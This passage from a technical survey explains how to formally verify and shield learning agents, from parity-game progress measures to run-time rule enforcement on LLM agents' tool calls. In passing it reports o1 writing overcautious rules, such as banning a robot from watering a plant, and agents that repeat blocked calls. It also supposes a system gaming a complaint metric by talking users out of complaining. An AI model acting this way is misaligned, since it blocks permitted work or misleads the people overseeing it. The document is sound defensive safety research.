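The labels count the moves left until the next charge. The move out of cell 3 raises the label, which the rule allows because cell 3 has priority 2 and the comparison ignores the number for priority 1. The pit gets no label, because its only move returns to the pit and the rule would require the label to be smaller than itself.

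Now suppose the robot must also break down only finitely often. If we give breakdowns priority 3, each label needs two numbers, such as (2, 5) for "at most two more breakdowns, and five moves to the charger". A breakdown must lower the first number but may reset the second. A visit to the charger may also reset the second number but must not raise the first.

The rule guarantees that Verifier wins every infinite play, for the same reason that the round numbers of the fixpoint iteration did. If the highest priority seen infinitely often were an odd number k, then from some point on the part of the label for priorities k and above would never rise and would fall infinitely often, which is impossible.

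For "never unsafe", the labels can all be 0, because the only positions with an odd priority are those where Refuter has already reached an unsafe state, and these stay unlabelled for the same reason as the pit. The measure then amounts to a closed set of safe states, which is again an inductive invariant.

Jurdziński and Lazić explain that, on a finite graph, a measure that labels every position exists if and only if Verifier can win from every position. Srivathsan's *Solving parity games using progress measures* describes an algorithm that finds the smallest labels by starting with zeros everywhere and raising a label wherever the rule fails. Each number in a label belongs to a priority and never has to exceed the number of positions with that priority, so if a label would have to go higher, Verifier loses from that position. Jurdziński and Lazić compress the labels to get a quasipolynomial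 algorithm whose memory use grows only slightly faster than the number of positions.

### Infinite graphs

The argument for the rule concerns a single play and does not depend on the number of positions, so it also works on infinite graphs. Whole numbers may not be enough as labels there. In the tree whose root has branches of length 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, every run from the root ends, but a label at the root that counts the remaining moves would have to be larger than every whole number. The ordinals include such numbers, the first of which is ω. Ordinals also cannot decrease forever, so the proof still holds.

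*Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics* (Kura and Unno, 2026) uses this to check formulas about programs with unbounded variables. The method replaces every μ with ν and adds the condition that each return to a variable obeys a progress measure. One closed set then proves the new formula, and therefore the original.

One of their examples is the claim that, for every whole number x from 1 upwards, a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step eventually reaches x. The game has infinitely many positions, but the certificate is just the set of pairs (x, y) with y ≤ x, where y is the counter's value and each pair is labelled x − y. If y is below x, the next pair is still in the set and its label is smaller by 1. If y equals x, the counter has reached x.

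Kura and Unno's solver, MuValPPM, searches for both the set and the labels. They compared it with two earlier solvers, allowing 300 seconds per problem.

| Solver | Solved, of 202 temporal-logic problems | Solved, of 1,222 termination problems | Termination problems only this solver solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuValPPM | 189 | 986 | 6 |
| MuVal | 192 | 1,016 | 14 |
| MuStrat | 175 | 811 | 39 |

The new solver did slightly worse than MuVal, so its simpler theory hasn't yet produced a better tool. But the solvers succeed on different problems, and together they solved 1,066 of the termination problems. Those problems concern programs with integer variables, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would work on a neural policy with thousands of ReLU units.

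### Training a network to be the certificate

The certificate can come from anywhere, since only the check has to be sound. Researchers often train a second neural network that only computes the certificate's value in each state. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that most of this work uses.

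1. The learner evaluates the candidate V at sample states and adjusts its weights to reduce violations of the conditions.
2. The verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold in every state.
3. If it finds violations, it adds those states to the samples, and the learner tries again.
4. If it proves every condition, the loop ends with a certificate.

The learner can keep the policy fixed and train only the certificate, which suits an agent that already exists, or it can train both together. If it trains both, the proof covers the retrained policy, and the original may still be unsafe.

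The second step has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many evaluations. Suppose V must fall at every step, the type of condition used to prove progress. The verifier evaluates V only at the points of a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the policy π and the environment f.

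If a state lies within τ of a grid point, its value differs from the grid point's by at most L_V·τ. The policy's action differs by at most L_π·τ, so the next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ and its value by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ. It is therefore enough if, at every grid point, V falls by more than τK, where:

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Suppose V falls by 0.1 at each grid point, and the state space is a unit square. If all three constants are 1, then K = 3 and a grid of about 900 points is enough. If they are all 10, then K = 1,110 and the grid needs about 123 million points. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also penalise large Lipschitz constants during training, and their verifier refines the grid only where the check fails.

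*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems. Success isn't guaranteed, because gradient descent can get stuck and a new candidate can be worse than the last. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), training on counterexamples alone often doesn't produce networks that are easy to verify. Training works better if it also aims to improve the verifier's bounds, which is possible because α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable functions of the weights.

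The verifier also limits how many variables the system can have. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that SMT solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows, and that approximate solvers can return false counterexamples, which waste training rounds. Some researchers instead check the conditions at random states. This scales much better, but it shows only that the conditions probably hold outside a small region. Runs may leave the invariant from that region, so the check can't prove that the policy never reaches an unsafe state.

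### Certificates for random systems

If random disturbances can push an agent into an unsafe state, however rarely, no inductive invariant exists. A certificate can then only bound the probability of reaching one of those states. Chatterjee and colleagues give the conditions for a stochastic barrier function, which proves that the agent stays safe forever with probability at least p.

- V is never negative.
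- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value after one step is no higher than its current value.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. If it is never negative and starts at 1 or less, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1/λ chance of reaching λ coins, because a higher chance would make the gambler's expected wealth greater than one coin. If the quantity is at least λ = 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, the probability of an accident is at most 1 − p.

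For example, suppose a robot starts ten steps from a pit on an endless path. Each move takes it one step away with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. At x steps from the pit, let V = (2/3)^(x − 10). The expected value of V after a move is 0.6 × (2/3)V + 0.4 × (3/2)V, which equals V. Since V is 1 at the start and about 57.7 at the pit, the probability that the robot ever falls in is at most 1/57.7, or about 1.7 percent.

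Unlike bounds for agents that face the same small risk at every step, this bound needs no time limit, because this robot tends to drift away from the danger. But the method can't prove that the robot never reaches the danger, because 1/(1 − p) is infinite when p = 1.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, also require V to fall by at least some fixed ε on average until the agent reaches a target. Such a V proves that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches the target without an accident. They trained networks for both V and the policy on three control tasks.

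High probabilities make such networks hard to check. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 in the initial states to a million in the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant is large. The networks in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) learn the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends supermartingales to the ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express. It builds these properties from requirements of the form "A happens only finitely often or B happens infinitely often". A parity condition is a list of such requirements, one for each odd priority k, where A is "a priority of at least k" and B is "a priority above k". The certificate for each requirement is a function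 V ≥ 0 that falls by at least ε on average where A holds without B, may rise by a bounded amount where B holds, and does not rise on average anywhere else.

In one of their examples, a process starts at 0 and chooses with equal probability between counting up through the positive numbers and counting down through the odd negative ones. The claim is that either the number is negative from some point on, or it is even infinitely often. The proof uses the function that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers. This function falls from 1 to 0 after every positive odd number, rises only after even numbers, and stays at 1 along the negative branch.

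Such certificates prove that a property holds with probability one, but some systems have the property and no certificate of this form. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler bets a dollar on each toss of a coin, which is fair while the gambler is out of debt and biased against the gambler while in debt. With probability one, the gambler ends up in debt forever. No such certificate can prove this, because the expected number of tosses before the first debt is infinite. If V fell by ε on average at each of those tosses, the expected number would be at most the initial value of V divided by ε.

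Abate and Ichtchenko closed this gap for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They split each property into simpler claims about reaching certain regions and staying there, and proved that a certificate exists whenever the property holds with probability one. This guarantee doesn't cover a robot's position, which is a real number. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) had already given certificates that bound the probability that an ω-regular property holds, and a way to search for them automatically when polynomials can describe the system.

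### How often the search succeeds

Cao and colleagues tested their language-model method on 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. Some tasks required a proof of safety and others a proof of stability, meaning that the system stays near a resting point. The language model could propose up to five certificates per system, and each system had a time limit of 40 minutes. The method found proofs for 81 of the 105 systems, and the whole run took two and a half hours.

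The two ways of checking worked best together. The method proved 57 systems with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Among the certificates that passed, SMT solvers checked those for systems described by polynomials in 1.7 seconds on average, but could check only 18 of the 40 others. Lean could check 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes each on average.

FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains neural certificates, could handle 49 of the systems. It proved eight, and only five of those proofs still held when Cao and colleagues removed simplifications such as ignoring a small region around the resting point. The language-model method proved 38 of the same 49. Neural certificates still have some use, since FOSSIL and four other tools between them proved two systems that the language-model method couldn't.

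The 24 systems without a proof may still have the required property. The search may have failed because the system is unsafe, the guesses were poor or the solver was too slow. Even a counterexample rules out only the candidate. If the proposed invariant for the two-unit network is the range from 4 to 6, the verifier will report that x = 6 can lead to 6.5, although the system is safe. Model checking a finite system, by contrast, ends with either a proof or a run that reaches an unsafe state.

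Cao and colleagues' policies are also short formulas, such as −x₁/(1 + x₁²), which makes the checks far easier than for a trained network. With a neural policy, the third condition of a barrier certificate contains the whole network, and checking it is as hard as answering any other question about a single decision. An engineer who doesn't need the network could deploy the formula instead, as with VIPER's decision trees, and the proof would then cover the deployed policy.

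## Restricting the policy's actions with a solved safety game

If a policy fails the checks described so far, the engineer has at best a counterexample and still no safe agent. Retraining may fix that fault but introduce another. Games can also help keep an agent safe without checking its policy. A program computes in advance which actions leave the agent able to avoid unsafe states, and a small component blocks the others.

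### A game between the agent and its environment

In this game, the agent chooses an action in each state, and the environment chooses one of that action's possible outcomes. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which the agent can win, we take the formula νX.(safe ∧ □X) and replace □X with "the agent has an action all of whose outcomes lie in X". The states with such an action are the controllable predecessors of X. If [left]X means that every outcome of going left lies in X, the formula for the corridor is:

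νX.(safe ∧ ([left]X ∨ [right]X))

In the model-checking game for this formula, Verifier chooses at ∨, so here Verifier does play the part of the agent.

The iteration starts with all five cells, and the first round removes the pit. From each of the other cells, "left" leads to a cell that is still in the set, so the second round removes nothing. The winning region is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3}. The program then permits exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in this region.

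| Cell | "Left" leads to | "Right" leads to | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | left, right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | left, right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 (pit) | left |
| 3 | 2 | 4 (pit) | left |

Policy B breaks this table only in cell 2, and replacing that one action with "left" turns it into policy A.

The winning region is often smaller than the set of safe states. Suppose cell 3 is so icy that either action there can drop the robot into the pit. The second round then removes cell 3, the iteration ends with {0, 1, 2}, and the program no longer permits "right" in cell 1. If every action in every cell could drop the robot into the pit, the winning region would be empty, and no restriction on the robot's actions could make it safe.

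The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this computation as a backward search. The program first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then repeatedly marks every state in which each action could lead to a dangerous state, until it finds no more. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, as it did when the policy was fixed.

### Why the guarantee holds for any network

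The component that enforces the table is called a shield. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for systems that continually react to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. The engineer supplies a safety requirement and a finite model of the environment, which can be a coarse abstraction. A program combines the two into a safety game, solves it and outputs the permitted actions.

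One of their examples is a water tank that must neither run dry nor fill up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit the engineer never wrote down. From 94 litres, three seconds at the highest inflow could bring the level to 100.

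Every permitted action leads only to states in the winning region, and every state in the region has at least one permitted action, so a run that starts in the region never leaves it. This is enough to prove safety however the agent picks among the permitted actions. The network can therefore be of any size, choose at random, or change its weights after every training step.

This removes one of the five premises of the argument for a certificate, because nobody has to know which action the policy takes in each state. It also takes the policy's memory, such as a recurrent network's state vector or a language model's context, out of the state space. That memory made the exact check hopeless, but a shield only has to keep track of the environment. However, the certificate covers only the agent together with its shield, so there is no guarantee about the network if an engineer removes the shield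 after training.

A shield also forbids only the actions it must. A forbidden action can lead outside the winning region, where the environment can force an accident whatever the agent does, so any shield that allowed the action would lose the guarantee. In the terms of *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shielding, the table is the maximally permissive winning strategy of the game.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses one. Several learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is forbidden, so it can be added to a finished policy. If the network ranks its actions, the post-shield can take the highest-ranked action that the table permits.

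During training, a post-shield makes it unclear which action should get credit for a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues either punish the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement action earned. In both cases, the trained network may still propose forbidden actions.

The experiments were small. The shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank each took at most two seconds to compute. A network with three hidden layers learned to drive the car around a block, while the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the network's only input was the screen, while the shield used the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shield left the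 agent's performance unchanged and prevented every violation of its two rules, one of which was to surface before the oxygen ran out.

### Continuous, random and partly hidden environments

The same game works with continuous states if a program can compute the winning region. Take the system x′ = x + 0.5u + w from the section on abstractions, where w lies between −1 and 1 and the safe range is 1 to 9. The next state is certain to be safe exactly when x + 0.5u lies between 2 and 8. At x = 9, a shield must therefore require u ≤ −2. If a network outputs 0 there, the shield can replace it with −2. If the motor can produce any u from −2 to 2, the whole safe range is winning. If it can produce only −1 to 1, the winning region is empty, because the motor can shift the state by at most 0.5 per step while the disturbance can shift it by 1.

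Few systems are this simple, so researchers compute shields for continuous systems on grids or with the geometric shapes that reachability tools use. As with any abstraction, the shield is sound only if the model includes every possible move between grid cells.

When no action is entirely safe, a shield can limit the risk instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of shield. In the review's version, the shield permits an action if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of an accident within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε.

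This rule doesn't limit the total risk to ε. Suppose one action carries a 10 percent risk, another carries none, and ε is 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could always take the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A shield that tracked the risks already taken would avoid this, but it would be harder to compute and would restrict an agent for past risks even though they caused no accident.

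The review tests the method on a simulated delivery drone that the wind blows off course with 5 percent probability at each step. With a horizon of 20 steps and no risk allowed (ε = 0), the drone learned to fly around a group of buildings. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than a drone without a shield. These two drones learned faster and earned more reward than the drone without a shield or the one with ε = 0.

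If the shield can't observe the exact state, it has to track the set of states the robot might be in. For example, if the robot might be in cell 1 or cell 2 of the corridor, the shield must forbid "right", which is safe only in cell 1. A model with 40 states has about a trillion such sets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes) notes that finding a policy that is sure to reach a goal and avoid danger in such environments is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Satisfiability solvers still handle many practical cases well, and the paper uses them to compute its shields.

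### Liveness, or why blocking isn't enough

Suppose the robot must also keep returning to a charger in cell 2. A shield that only blocks actions can't enforce this, because it can't stop the robot from staying in cell 0 forever. The new requirement turns the safety game into a parity game, with priority 2 for the charger's cell and 1 for the others. The agent can win from cells 0 to 3, for example by following policy A.

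No table of permitted actions captures every way to win this game. The robot can wait in cell 0 for any finite number of moves and still win, but it loses if it waits forever. A table that permits "left" in cell 0 lets the robot stay there forever, and a table that forbids it also rules out the harmless delays.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this with strategy templates, which place three kinds of condition on the agent's actions.

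- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to the states of a "live group", it must keep taking actions from that group.

In the corridor, "right" is unsafe in cells 2 and 3. "Right" in cell 0 forms one live group, and "right" in cell 1 forms another. Together, these conditions ensure that the robot keeps returning to the charger.

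The shield counts how often the agent has visited a live group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. It adds γ times this count to the probability of those actions, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose γ is 0.1 and a policy in cell 0 goes right with probability 0.1. After ten such visits, the probability of going right is (0.1 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 55 percent. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, it removes "left" after 170 visits, and the agent must then go right.

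A larger γ enforces the requirement sooner but gives the agent less time to pursue its reward. On 383 random grids, this method sent a robot to the required region much more often than random exploration did, with a similar average reward. It also made a simulated lunar lander touch down on its pad, although the original policy had learned only to land safely somewhere. The lander's shield used a grid over the continuous state space. Anand and colleagues leave it to future work to find abstractions whose guarantees of both safety and progress carry over to the original system.

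Liveness also makes the number of priorities matter again. The time to compute a template is roughly nᵈ for n states and d priorities.

### Rules for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, such as a command to delete a file or send a payment. Software can intercept each call before it runs, as a post-shield does. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 work this way, but they differ in what they prove.

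*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule fires before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not asks the user to confirm. Checking the rules takes a few milliseconds, while the agents tested take 10 to 25 seconds per task. The method does not prove that the rules suffice. For instance, one rule makes a car keep greater distances once a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour, braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop. Solving a safety game would have given that distance, as it gave the 93 litres.

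AgentSpec stopped over 90 percent of the unsafe programs a coding agent tried to run when its rules were written by hand. Rules written by the language model o1 caught 87 percent of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Some of o1's rules covered only the sensitive files named in its examples, and another banned a household robot from pouring anything, even water onto a plant.

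*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model turns a request such as "never email anyone outside the company" into a Python function and a set of conditions that the function must meet. The verifier Nagini then proves that the function meets them. While the agent runs, another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and the function allows or rejects the action.

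The proof therefore covers the function but not the agent. It doesn't establish that the conditions express what the user wanted, that the extracted inputs are correct, or that a series of allowed actions is harmless. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must check the conditions themselves. In their tests, the attack success rate had already dropped to zero before they added the formal proof, so the tests don't show how much protection the proof adds.

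The table shows results with and without enforcement. The figures for VeriGuard are for agents under attack.

| System and agent | Violations: without → with | Tasks completed: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% (safe tasks) |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% → 0% | 42.1% → 63.3% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% → 0% | 56.7% → 67.3% |
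| VeriGuard, GPT-4.1 | 63.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 57.1% |
| VeriGuard, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% → 0% | 89.0% → 85.1% |

Other systems can enforce the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening their account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) constrains the model while it writes a tool call, so that every finished call obeys the rules. In its tests, the agents followed the rules every time. But according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), run-time monitors generally guarantee safety for only one or a few steps.

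*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a true shield by solving a game. Language models translate a company manual into temporal logic, and a program then builds a game between the agent and its tools and computes a strategy template. Under a travel manual, for example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may not finish until it has made the booking. When MENTOR blocks a call, it also suggests one that would make progress, because agents tend to repeat a blocked call if they are told only that it isn't allowed. With MENTOR, small open models followed the manuals better than proprietary models without a shield. The game is solved exactly, but nobody has proved that the translation matches the manual, and MENTOR also relies on another language model to interpret the task and the tools' replies.

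Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, build a shield from logs of earlier runs. They describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write files". Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of an accident within k calls that any agent behind the shield could cause from situation s. If s is neither unsafe nor a stopped state, then:

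Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The maximum covers only permitted calls. Since nobody knows the probabilities P exactly, the program uses the worst values statistically consistent with the logs. The resulting bound holds for every agent behind the shield, so a company can switch to a new model without repeating the analysis.

Seven agents caused no accidents in 1,050 test episodes. If those episodes were independent and equally risky, they would show only that the accident rate is probably below 0.3 percent. The certificate can bound the accident rate of untested agents, but it assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of 0.01, the bound for a 20-call task can rise by ten percentage points.

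### Cost, size and the need for a model

Some people object that interventions make agents less useful. In the table above, the household robot and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed fewer tasks with interventions. A shield that forbids everything except stopping also satisfies Baheri and Wei's conditions, and they call such a shield "safe and useless".

The response to a violation affects both how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Miculicich and colleagues found that the agent completed no tasks when the first violation ended the whole task, and 38 percent when only the offending action was blocked. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62 percent but let 12 percent of attacks through. Also halting the offending tool call stopped practically all attacks, and the agent completed 63 percent of tasks.

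Blocking can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a forbidden change would have silently corrupted a database and made the task impossible to complete. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Its checks raised this success rate from 32.4 to 47.6 percent in airline customer service and from 41.0 to 47.8 percent in retail. Without the checks, 52 of the 239 retail tasks that the benchmark counted as passed contained a violation.

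A strict shield can also prevent an agent from recovering from an unsafe state. If a power grid has several overloaded lines, one action may not fix them all, and a shield that permits only actions with fully safe results blocks every partial repair. *SiLR* (2026) instead simulates each proposed action and compares the violations on every line before and after it.

The number of states is a harder problem. Leaving out the policy removes the largest part of the model, which can also omit whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from such a reduced model and can replace its probabilities with an adversary's choices. The review reports shields for environments with billions of states, but says real applications may need far more.

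The objection that shielding needs an environment model has the weakest reply. Alshiekh and colleagues answer that a model is unavoidable, because whether an action is safe depends on what it can lead to. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities. Baheri and Wei do use probabilities, which they learn from logs, but they still need a complete list of each call's possible results. In the corridor, a shield built from a model that left out the two-cell slide would permit "right" in cell 2.

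## What the proof assumes about the world, the sensors and the arithmetic

A missing arrow undermines a proof about a finished policy just as it undermines a shield. Policy A is safe in the corridor because a rightward move takes the robot at most two cells. If someone polishes the floor and the robot can now slide three, Policy A still goes right in cell 1, so the robot can move from cell 0 to cell 1 and from there into the pit. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model has no arrow for the three-cell slide.

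### Conservative models and learned models

An engineer can guard against missing arrows by adding to the model every arrow that might exist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends such conservative models wherever feasible. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, it suggests listing possible behaviours and proving safety for each.

Extra arrows can't make an unsafe policy look safe, but they can rule out useful policies. If the corridor model includes slides of three cells, a safe policy can go right only in cell 0. If it includes slides of four cells, even that move can end in the pit, and a robot that starts in cell 0 has to stay there.

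The engineer can instead estimate from data how the robot's moves turn out. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 rightward moves and never slides three cells. If the moves are independent and equally risky, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the probability of such a slide is below about one in a thousand. Even a risk that small adds up over a long run, as it did for policy B.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90 percent. It tends to zero as n grows, so the certificate no longer guarantees that the policy never reaches an unsafe state.

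Someone also has to justify the value of ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a model together with a measurable error. But an error measured on past data is informative about future error only if conditions stay the same. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that learned models shift the burden of testing against reality but do not remove it.

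Another safeguard is to keep checking the model while the agent runs. In the self-driving system that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, monitors test whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of safety rules. In the corridor, a monitor that detects a slide from cell 0 to cell 3 could switch the robot to a policy that always goes left. But if the first three-cell slide starts in cell 1, the robot is already in the pit when the monitor detects the slide. Monitors therefore help most when a model's first errors are harmless.

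### What a camera image shows

The closed loop also depends on the observation O(s) that the policy receives in state s. Suppose the robot's position sensor can be off by one cell. When the robot is in cell 2, the sensor may report cell 1, and policy A then goes right and may slide into the pit. To keep the proof sound, the engineer has to draw the arrows for every observation the sensor could deliver in each state.

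An engineer can easily specify which readings a position sensor could give in a particular state if its maximum error is known. For a camera, the engineer would need to specify every image that could occur when, for example, a pedestrian is ten metres ahead. The pedestrian may be crouching, carrying an umbrella or half hidden behind a van. A greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels is a list of 240,000 numbers, and no known formula defines which of these lists show a pedestrian. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same point with a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not the way they recognise their own mother. A trained network could serve as the definition, but the proof would then treat the network's mistakes as correct.

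Many verification tools avoid the problem by considering all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that many real changes are not small in every pixel. If a camera moves slightly, pixels along every edge in the picture can switch from dark to light. Their method instead calculates how the image changes with the state and bounds the result.

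When a scene is too complicated for such calculations, researchers train a second network to generate the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi down the centre of a runway, and acknowledged that the guarantee depends on how well the generator reproduces the images the camera would capture.

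In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested this approach on emergency braking for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from the camera image, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to decide, for each cell, whether a car starting there always stops in time.

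| Image generator | Structural similarity to real test frames (maximum 1) | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The "real" frames here come from a simulator. The greyscale proof is complete, whereas the previous best method left 38 percent of the cells undecided. But the greyscale proof uses the earlier generator, which reproduces the scene's average brightness but not its structure, so the proof covers images that look little like the frames they should represent. The new generator is more faithful, and its variations correspond to physical conditions such as lighting. Nearly all its undecided cells were ones that the program hadn't yet analysed.

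Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the benchmark's distance-reading network with one that is easier to verify. The original network's average error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the replacement. But in about ten GPU-hours, the program could prove only 10 cells safe with the original and 120 with the replacement. They state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera.

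A proof can also leave out the images and bound only the error in the perception network's output. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) derives such a bound from recorded runs.

1. Record 1,500 runs and note the largest perception error in each.
2. Sort these errors and take the 1,426th smallest as the bound.
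3. Compute every state the system can reach if the error never exceeds the bound.

A new run stays within the bound with probability at least 95 percent, because its largest error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. Geng and colleagues use different bounds in different regions, because perception is often worse in some places. In one test, a simulated model racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner. They proved, with 95 percent confidence, that the car stays more than 20 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. The computation took over 200 hours.

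A 5 percent chance of exceeding the bound is high for a safety certificate. Over 14 independent runs, the guaranteed probability that every run stays within the bound falls below 50 percent. A run that exceeds the bound may not crash, but the proof no longer covers it. The ranking argument also requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so a mirror on the wall or a different floor can invalidate the 95 percent guarantee.

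### Writing down "unsafe"

The unsafe states of a moving machine are often relatively easy to define. The ACAS Xu check, for example, defined a collision by the distance between the two aircraft. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which concerns AI agents that control physical machines, lists geofences and speed limits among the requirements that are easier to specify.

Even "the car never hits a pedestrian" can be defined without referring to pixels, because the environment model can represent a pedestrian as a position and a speed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can often define safety for a whole vehicle when they can't define correctness for its object detector. The proof has to account for pixels only when it describes what the policy observes.

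Harm that an agent does through language is much harder to label. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the environment model would have to include much of the world. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what a network believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

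A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of user complaints, may track harm well in ordinary use. It can stop doing so once a system optimises for it, for example by talking users out of complaining. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Tools cause a similar problem even when every action is precisely defined, as a reader points out in the LessWrong discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to specify that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the engineer would need to know every way in which every other system on the internet can fail.

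*Containment Verification* (2026) therefore limits its proofs to conditions on an agent's actions, their arguments and the state of the system. Such conditions can express a rule like "no payment above the approved limit", but not truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because those depend on what the agent's words mean.

A language model can translate a rule in everyday language into a logical formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which reviewed 38 studies, found that such translations are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance, much as policy B received a certificate because the formula used ◇ instead of □.

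### The program that runs

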